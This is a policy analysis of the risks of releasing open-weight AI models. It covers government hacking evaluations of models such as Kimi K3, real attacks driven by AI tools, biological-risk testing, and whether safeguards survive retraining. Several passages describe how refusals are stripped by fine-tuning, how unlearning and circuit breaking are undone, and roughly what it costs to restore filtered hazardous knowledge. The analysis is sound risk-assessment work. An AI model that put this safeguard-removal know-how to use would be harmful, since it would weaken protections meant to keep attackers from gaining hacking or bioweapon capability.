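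How much harm an open release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. A model may add a lot compared with a web search, less compared with a closed model, and nothing compared with last month's open release. The harm also depends on the attacker, since a model that is useless to a government laboratory might be valuable to an amateur with a year to spare. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) found that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague. Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

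Open release can also add unintended harm. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may end up with a less safe one. Users can run an open model without the hidden marks that some closed providers add to AI-generated text and images, which makes fakes harder to trace. But Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely than closed release, and they left that risk out of their framework.

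Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough to decide whether to publish. It doesn't weigh the added harm against the benefits, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### When small increases add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases in risk can add up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues both raise this objection. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so the method doesn't measure the total increase.

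Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI give the same warning about the company's own models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They argue that developers should consider the absolute level of danger as well as how much a release adds to it. OpenAI relied on their work when it published its gpt-oss models.

The objection to the marginal calculation is much stronger when a government relies on it than when a single developer does. If an equally capable model is already public, a developer who withholds another prevents almost no harm, so the marginal calculation is right for that decision. But a government that writes a rule for all developers is deciding on the whole series of releases, so it should compare a world in which the series continues with one in which it stops.

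One remedy is to fix the baseline, for example by comparing every new model with the best open model of January 2026. A fixed baseline would show the accumulated danger, but it would also attribute to each new release harm that earlier ones had made possible. It could also lead a national government to overestimate what its rule would prevent, because domestic law can't stop foreign developers from releasing models. The fairest estimate leaves out any harm that foreign models would cause regardless.

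### How far open models lag in hacking

There is more evidence on marginal risk for cyberattacks than for any other harm. AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and its July 2026 study measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

The study used two kinds of test. In the first, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. AISI rated 18 of the tasks as suitable for a technical person without security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". To take over the network, an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

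GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was the best open-weight model at the time. It matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at every difficulty level of the narrow tasks. On the simulated network it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

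These figures are for the best open model, and others can be further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out.

The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although each attempt would be less likely to get far. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models always solved.

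Low prices also let people without much money or expertise use the largest open models, because they can rent access to the standard version from a hosting company for a few dollars. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes expertise and a lot of computing power, but this reasoning applies only to people who need a private, modified copy. However, a hosting company knows which models its customers use, so it may be able to monitor them in a way that nobody can monitor a private machine.

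AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly in its study, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The simulated network had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its results on narrow tasks, for two reasons. It has fewer networks than tasks, and it can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI also warns against applying the figures to other abilities, such as biology.

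### Kimi K3 and the hardest attacks

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. They released the results on July 23, 2026. The tests used the same simulated network and ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks involve writing attacks on real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

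| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the American models on the hardest attacks. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of them. A separate test by the security company Irregular also found a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, but no confirmed successes on Irregular's harder set of challenges (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

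Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it initial access. Four closed models had already completed the same attack, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

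Open models can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps that AISI had recorded. An open model that in July matched the best closed model of March would have been only four months behind, but much less capable than those two. The lag in months helps in estimating how soon an ability may spread, and the scores show what attackers who rely on open models still can't do.

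The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another reason for the gap. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's outputs, those outputs would have included few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. K3 could then match Claude in ordinary programming without learning Claude's most dangerous skills. This explanation depends on the disputed distillation claim. If the explanation is right, a closed developer's filters also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open models.

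UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but criminals normally have to use those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 may be more useful to someone who can't get past them than a stronger model that refuses to help, so comparing the models' scores understates the harm added by publishing Kimi K3's weights.

The results were also soon out of date, because GLM-5.3 came out in August. Its scores suggest that open models are catching up sooner at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Defenders also need to find vulnerabilities in order to repair their software.

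### What attackers have done with open models

Tests show what a model could do for an attacker, but evidence of what attackers had actually done was scarce until late 2026. The Centre for Future Generations observed that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues warned against treating that as evidence of safety.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected some increase in harm. An earlier NCSC assessment judged that capable open models probably made it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. In September 2026, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

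Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by November the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September, across several sectors. Attackers were using programs that direct an AI model through an attack with little human help. Security teams had originally built such programs to test their own defences. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the wide availability of these programs, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. One of the programs, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

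These attacks exploited known kinds of weakness. The NCSC found that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper, more thorough and more persistent, so attackers might find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes instead of years. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though this may change. Good basic security would have prevented nearly all of them. On this evidence, AI has mostly increased the number of attacks and the risk of neglecting security, and has given attackers few new abilities.

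It is harder to say how much of the increase published weights caused. The NCSC mentioned open models and illegal resellers together, and restricting releases would not stop resellers. If 60 of every 100 attacks used open models, but 45 of those 60 would otherwise have been carried out with stolen access or an older model, open release would have added 15 attacks. Nobody has published the figures needed for this calculation.

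The November report overturns part of the 2024 estimate by Kapoor and colleagues, who knew of no successful criminal use. It also casts doubt on their assumption that the balance between attack and defence would stay roughly the same. In September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences weren't yet reliable enough. Zhang cites an early poll of experts that leaned the same way.

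Attackers can tolerate unreliable tools more easily than defenders can. If an attacker's AI makes a mistake, the attacker usually tries again, but a defensive system that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network may do as much damage as a break-in. Attackers also need to find only one way in. If a company has 200 weaknesses and a 99% chance of fixing each, it has about a 13% chance of fixing them all (0.99^200). But defenders can inspect and repair their own systems before anyone attacks, which helps most when they get a new ability first.

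### Biological weapons

The most thorough published test of what an open release might add in biology is OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. OpenAI compared its fine-tuned version of the larger gpt-oss model with its closed model o3 and with several rival open-weight models.

The modified model was about as capable as o3 and slightly more capable than rival open models. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

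OpenAI labels a model "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers decided that even the modified version didn't reach this level. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as the unmodified gpt-oss, or nearly as well.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in a reassuring result, but it didn't modify rival models in the same way as its own, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 may instead underestimate what gpt-oss added. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, on the theory that a determined attacker could get around the public version's safeguards. If those safeguards hold in practice, the public version offers an attacker less than the one tested,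 and publishing gpt-oss adds more than the comparison suggests.

The same researchers tried to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability, with little success. It still performed worse than o3, and on OpenAI's simulated networks every model they tested, including o3, failed every time unless given hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack without hints. The networks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how quickly a reassuring test result can go out of date. Wallace and colleagues themselves expected that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

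Studies that measure how much access to a model helps people are more informative than the model's scores on written tests, because high scores don't prove that a novice could carry out an attack. Kapoor et al. cite two such studies from early 2024, by Mouton et al. and Patwardhan et al., which both found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed for a biological attack.

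Those studies tested much weaker models than today's. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models during 2025 because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. OpenAI, for example, treated its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology that July. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. None of these companies had shown that its model would enable an attack, either, so the evidence had gone from mildly reassuring to inconclusive as the models improved.

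The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also put open models less than a year behind closed ones on general benchmarks. If the same lag applies to biological ability, open models comparable to ChatGPT Agent were available by the summer of 2026, without the safeguards that OpenAI had considered necessary. That is a serious possibility, but it is inferred from general scores, and data filtering could keep an open model's biological knowledge well below its general ability if such safeguards prove durable.

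### What the lag buys defenders

How much the lag helps defenders depends on how fast they can act. If defenders start when the closed model appears, and protect half of the remaining targets every *h* months, the share still exposed when an equivalent open model arrives after a lag of *L* months is:

share still exposed = 2^(−L/h)

The table uses three illustrative speeds. The first could describe well-run companies installing a software fix, the second could describe neglected computers receiving one, and the third could describe a defence against a new disease.

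| Time to protect half of the remaining targets | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 24 months | 89% | 82% | 75% |

The shrinking lag matters most for neglected computers, which fall between the fastest and slowest speeds. The share of them exposed rises from 10% to 40% as the lag falls from ten months to four. At the fastest speed, few targets remain exposed even with a four-month lag, while at the slowest, most remain exposed whatever the lag. A rule that delayed publication by three months would halve the 40% figure for neglected computers, but would reduce the exposed share in biology only from 89% to 82%.

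Early access to a closed model also helps software defenders find the actual flaws in their programs so they can repair them. Defenders may also have to act faster than they are used to. On December 1, 2026, after two closed OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built, the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If open models still lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, they will have the same ability between April and July 2027, counting from that day.

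Early access is much less useful in biology. Scientists might learn from it that a model could help someone build a weapon, but not which pathogen an attacker would choose, so they couldn't finish a vaccine in advance. Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to go from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to their first approvals, even though governments spent heavily to speed them up, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Eleven months is longer than any lag AISI has measured for hacking. Amodei expects a defence against a deliberately engineered virus to take years.

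Some biological defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, work against many pathogens, so nobody has to predict which one an attacker will use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this screening among the ways to build resilience, but finds little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-related threats. Until these defences are in place and tested, a few months' delay would do little to reduce the danger from an open model that gave real help to biological attackers.

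## Can safeguards be built into a model whose weights are public?

Since a few months' delay would do little against biological weapons, a developer might instead try to publish a model that can't help anyone build them. It is hard to make such a safeguard last once strangers can retrain the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how well these safeguards work in practice as a key gap in the evidence, although major developers have begun to use them. Experiments since 2025 have filled part of that gap. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model mostly fail. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data works much better, but researchers have tried it openly only on small models, and mostly in biology and medicine.

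### Refusals change behaviour, not knowledge

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. If the collection includes papers on dangerous viruses, the model learns from those as well. After pretraining, the developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests.

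Kim (2026), in *The Open-Weight Problem*, explains that refusal training protects an open model poorly because it teaches the model not to use some of what it knows but leaves that knowledge in the weights. An attacker can therefore remove the refusals with little further training, without having to teach the model subjects such as virology.

Since OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, hundreds of versions with refusals removed have appeared, according to Özcan and colleagues, and thousands of similar versions of other models are available online.

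Refusal training is still worth doing. It turns away people who ask on impulse, and it protects ordinary users from answers they didn't want.

### Making refusals harder to remove

Researchers have tried to train models that keep refusing harmful requests after tampering. In one approach, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model to misbehave, then adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning has less effect. In another, the developer disturbs the model's internal signals during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. Enough data and computing will still undo any safeguard, so the aim is to make the work too slow or expensive for most attackers.

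These defences tend to perform better in the papers that propose them than in independent tests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best of them last for only a few hundred rounds of adjustments to the weights.

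*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against a common set of attacks. Five of the models included published defences. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general exam, since a model that answers dangerous questions with nonsense is no use to an attacker. None of the 21 models withstood the attacks, and preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave similar results.

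TAR, the defence that did most to limit the worst results, also cut the model's exam score from about 45% to 18% before anyone had attacked it. Some of the fall came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few developers would publish a model this badly damaged, and fewer people would choose it over an undamaged rival.

Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences against a deliberately weakened attack. This sometimes helped a great deal, but the defences still failed against the full-strength attack. A developer who trains a model to resist one kind of tampering learns little about whether it resists other kinds, and the attacker chooses which kind to use. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of attacks, but they think methods applied after pretraining may have fundamental limits.

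### Removing knowledge from a finished model

A more ambitious method, known as unlearning, is meant to remove the hazardous knowledge itself. The developer takes a finished model and trains it further on two sets of documents, one on the hazardous subject and one on ordinary subjects. This training scrambles the model's internal response to the first set while preserving its response to the second. If this worked reliably, a developer that discovered a dangerous ability after training could remove it without retraining the model from scratch.

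Methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model usually only suppress it, since the knowledge comes back easily. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested one of the best of these methods, circuit breaking, on hazardous biology. It suppressed the knowledge well as long as nobody altered the model, but fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, with no hazardous biology in it, quickly undid the protection.

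Replacing the knowledge with falsehoods has worked no better at scale. O'Brien and colleagues had one AI model rewrite thousands of biology papers with errors, some subtle and some absurd, and trained another model on the results. The false papers often raised that model's scores on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well on a multiple-choice exam.

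### Leaving the hazardous material out

Data filtering avoids the problem of removal, because the model never learns the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One saw all the data, and others saw versions with the hazardous biology filtered out. The filter works in two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list drawn from about 24,000 biology papers. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms, and these stay in the collection.
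2. A small language model, trained to recognise hazardous biology, reads the remaining documents and removes the ones it flags.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the program had caught, which was 8% to 9% of the collection and included a lot of harmless science. The two-stage filter is more precise and needs less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

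O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with an exam of harmless questions on subjects close to biological weapons, such as the engineering of viruses. A model can score 46% on the original exam by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by chance. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess, and added a version in which the model doesn't see the list of answers. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They scored no measurably worse on tests of unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

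O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology over 10,000 steps. The models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Their resistance to retraining was more than ten times that of the best methods applied after pretraining.

The ten-thousand-step attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip-hour. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. A shortage of good text to train on may still stop an attacker. The exam and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

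Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a finer filter that removes individual words and phrases and keeps the rest of the document. For example, it might cut a sentence about a disease from a news story about a war. Rathi and Radford couldn't afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology.

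The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, learned medicine as slowly as if it had been trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, whereas removing whole documents slowed learning only about 30-fold. The model scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology, and was unaffected in other subjects. Restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as restoring knowledge that an unlearning method had suppressed.

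Rathi and Radford also found that a model doesn't have to understand a subject to refuse questions about it, which answers an old objection to filtering out dangerous material. After the same refusal training, their filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. It had apparently learned to recognise subjects filtered out of its training data. However, it was poor at distinguishing between medical fields, so a developer couldn't easily train it to discuss some filtered subjects and refuse others.

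Filtering has also failed in practice. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found that one form of it had little effect on gpt-oss. It's hard to say why, because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how they chose it. A lenient filter may miss too much dangerous material, but a strict one also removes useful science. In an earlier study, Anthropic's researchers scored every document for harmfulness and removed those above a chosen cutoff. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, programming or prose, but left open how well a filter can separate dangerous science from related useful science.

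### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

A filtered model can't help a vaccine laboratory with advanced virology. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for such customers, but few could afford to train a leading model twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to get both models from one training run. The research firm AE Studio did the work with Anthropic.

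Their method adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to each layer of the model for every hazardous subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions. The virology module always learns from the paper, while the general weights learn from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. With four subjects, the output of this part of each layer is:

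output = general part + m₁ × module 1 + m₂ × module 2 + m₃ × module 3 + m₄ × module 4

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off, so four modules allow 2^4, or 16, combinations. A developer could delete the dangerous modules from a copy of the model, publish that copy, and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers.

Roland and colleagues score each model against an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model does, and 0.5 means it predicts that text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. Their simplest experiment used children's stories, with four story topics standing in for hazardous subjects. They removed the topics in three ways and then tried to restore them with a little retraining.

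| Method | Score on removed topics | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the module | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering the data | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.84 | 0.98 |

All the scores are high because stories on different topics share most of their language. Deleting a module worked as well as filtering, but retraining undid almost all of the unlearning.

A more realistic experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus 40 million tokens in each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module again worked as well as filtering the training data, and it barely affected general performance.

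The modules outperformed filtering when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels that identify hazardous documents. The filtered model learned from the unlabelled documents left in its general data and scored 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, while the modular model scored 0.60. Once a module has specialised in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers too. This could matter a great deal because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

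A simpler alternative did about as well in most of the tests. The developer trains a model on filtered data, then adds the hazardous knowledge through a small detachable set of weights called an adapter. This method did no better than filtering when labels were missing, and its performance fell when several adapters were active at once. Neither problem would affect a developer that had good labels and only wanted to publish the filtered model.

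In July, Anthropic cited this research as a promising way to make open models safer. Anthropic publishes no open-weight models, and its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used the method in any production model and may never do so. A developer would also have to choose which subjects get their own modules before training, so if testers later found a danger in another subject, there would be no module to delete.

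### From small models to large ones

All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones supporters of restriction worry about. The usual rule of thumb gives an estimate of the training compute for the largest model in each study.

| Study | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Knowledge removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10^20 | Medicine |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | 3 × 10^21 | Virology and three other subjects |
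| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | Hazardous biology |

Meta used about 1,700 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B as O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their models. Even the largest model in the table is below the lowest threshold campaigners proposed in 2023.

Encouragingly, these safeguards have tended to work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering slowed learning of the targeted knowledge more as models grew. Roland and colleagues found the same for both filtering and modules, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their larger models also recovered less of the missing knowledge when retrained. But Roland and colleagues retrained every model on the same half a million tokens, so the attack was weaker relative to model size in the larger models. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text in their retraining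 attacks.

The improvement is also only relative. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that larger models still know more about the removed subject than smaller ones do. Suppose a small model trained with 100 units of compute scores 0.5 on virology after the removal, meaning it does as well as an ordinary model trained with 50 units. A large model trained with 10,000 units might score only 0.3, but it would match an ordinary model trained with 3,000. The large model would have lost a bigger share of its ability but would still be far more capable than the small one. A safety test therefore has to measure how much help the model gives, because that can increase even as the score falls.

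Casper and colleagues want experiments on how much harmless material a larger model would need to infer what a filter had removed. They also don't know whether models that learn more from each document will need stricter filters. A filter has to work in every language on the internet, and a developer may not discover that it has failed until an expensive training run is over.

Most of the experiments also stopped before the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation between modules would survive those stages. The experiments mainly measured how well the models predict text, which only indirectly indicates what someone could do with them.

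### Supplying the knowledge later

A model trained on data that excludes hazardous biology can still use that information when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a thousand questions on hazardous biology and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences held up when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstracts.

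How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. But a misuser may need help choosing between papers, noticing what the papers leave out, and working out what went wrong in the laboratory. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would be a poor substitute for one that knew the subject. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this in large models.

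Retraining is a more serious threat when a skilled team has its own data. A state weapons programme could afford the computing and already employs people who know what to teach the model. It could also train its own model, so forbidding the release wouldn't stop it either. Filtering is much more useful against a small group without expert knowledge, which would struggle to judge the quality of its training documents.

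The protection from filtering would weaken if someone restored the missing knowledge and published the resulting model, as people already do with models whose refusals they have removed. Far fewer people could restore knowledge than remove refusals, and they would have to collect dangerous material and then give it away. That is a reason to expect filtering to last longer than refusals, but a single such release would undo it for that model.

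### Hacking is harder to separate from programming

Filtering suits subjects that few documents cover and few users need. Hacking fits less well because it overlaps heavily with programming, an ability almost every customer wants. A model needs the same understanding of code to find a flaw whether the user intends to repair it or exploit it. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive cybersecurity among the abilities that filtering may be unable to separate.

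Roland and colleagues' experiment with a cybersecurity module doesn't settle the matter. They trained the module on research papers about operating systems, networks, security and cryptography, and the general part of the model on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but they didn't test whether it also made the model worse at finding or exploiting security flaws.

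Hacking skill is probably also easier to restore than biology knowledge. Teaching a model biology requires reliable text, and often a laboratory to check the answers. In software, a computer can show immediately whether an attempt worked, so a good programming model could improve through practice. This is an inference from how the two fields work, and no published experiment has compared them directly.

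Developers may still be able to limit a model's most advanced attack skills. Kimi K3 was good at programming but failed to complete any of the hardest browser attacks in the British and American tests, so programming and attack skills don't always rise together. But its developer hasn't shown that it held the model back on purpose, and GLM-5.3 improved quickly at both finding and exploiting flaws.

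Filtering also does little about bad behaviour that takes no specialised knowledge. Researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory procedure but not to be abusive. Developers may do better by adding good examples. In an experiment Kim describes, extra training documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and some of the benefit survived later training. That would help people who use the model as published, but wouldn't stop anyone from retraining it to behave badly.

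### One developer's care and another's release

As with voluntary testing, one developer's filtering does little good if a rival publishes an equally capable model without it, because attackers will use the rival's model.

Developers could more easily agree on a common standard if they had a reliable test of tamper resistance. Without such tests, a developer can advertise a safeguard that fails as soon as someone tries to remove it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with malicious retraining before release. Thinking Machines has since reported similar tests of its Inkling models.

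A developer could also withhold part of the model, letting users run most of the layers while it runs the rest on its own servers, where it could still refuse service. Casper and colleagues say that nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers, and that small private portions are easy to rebuild in the small models studied so far. Sending data between the user and the developer for every token would also make the model slow. A developer could instead publish encrypted weights, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters. With either approach, users couldn't run the whole model on their own, which is much of the reason for wanting the weights.

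### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some safeguards work whichever model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Someone who gets good instructions from an unfiltered model may still be unable to get the DNA. Özcan and colleagues call for more rigorous screening because AI is making expert knowledge easier to get.

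Screening DNA orders helps most if every supplier does it, since an attacker will look for one that doesn't. It can't stop an attack that needs no synthetic DNA, and it may miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble any on the list. Özcan and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes exchange information with the experts who protect such chokepoints, so the experts hear early about new AI abilities.

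Screening and filtering are more useful together. If each stopped four out of five would-be attackers, and the two obstacles were independent, one in 25 attackers would get past both. But someone skilled enough to restore a model's knowledge is probably also better than average at getting hold of materials, so the true figure would be higher.

### Where engineering can replace a restriction

Built-in safeguards come closest to replacing a restriction when the risk is that amateurs will gain specialised biological knowledge. They already work on small models, though those models were too weak to need restricting. The developer of a much larger model would have to filter the data before training, retrain a copy on hazardous material, let that copy consult documents, and show that it still gave a novice little extra help. That result would give the developer a strong case for publishing the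 weights, however much compute it had used. Nobody has yet shown this publicly for a frontier model. The same approach may work for chemical and nuclear weapons, which also depend on specialised knowledge, but there is less evidence for them.

For hacking, no safeguard tested so far can replace a restriction. Removing a model's hacking skill risks damaging the programming ability that makes it worth having, and users can remove its refusals. If a future open model's hacking ability were dangerous enough, governments would have to delay or prevent its release, or rely on defenders to repair their systems in time. Scams and harassment need little more than fluent writing, which no filter can remove from a useful model. Small models already write fluently, so restricting the largest ones wouldn't help either.

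## What would be lost by restricting open weights?

Built-in safeguards can't yet replace a restriction as protection against hacking, so a government might decide to stop some releases. The loss would depend on what people used instead. Most could still buy access to a closed model or download an open one trained with less compute than the threshold. They would lose only the extra value of an open model above the threshold over these alternatives, which is much less than the value of AI as a whole, or even of all open models.

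### Why the figures for free software don't carry over

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024), the best-known estimate of what free software is worth, calculates what it would cost to pay programmers to rewrite the open-source programs that companies use widely. Writing each program once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a program had to write its own version, the total would be $8.8 trillion, and companies would spend about 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

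The second method gives absurd results for AI models. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. If 10,000 companies used the resulting model, its value by this method would be $70 billion, the cost of 10,000 separate training runs. But no company would repeat the training when it could pay for a closed model instead.

Free weights also save users less than free software does. A program costs little to run, while a large model needs expensive chips for every answer. Most open models also fall behind newer ones within months, whereas companies can rely on a software library for decades.

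### What users would pay without open models

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied prices and usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of open and closed models. From May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on a test of graduate-level science and cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models. Nagle and Yue attribute most of the price gap to competition between hosts. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, an open model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5, a closed one.

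They then made two calculations. In the first, they looked for closed models that had a cheaper open rival with a better test score, and moved all the users of each one to the rival. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests at about a tenth of the price. Switching would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, depending on the test and on how they chose the replacement. They applied the median saving to an estimate of the whole market for 2025:

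70.6% × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion

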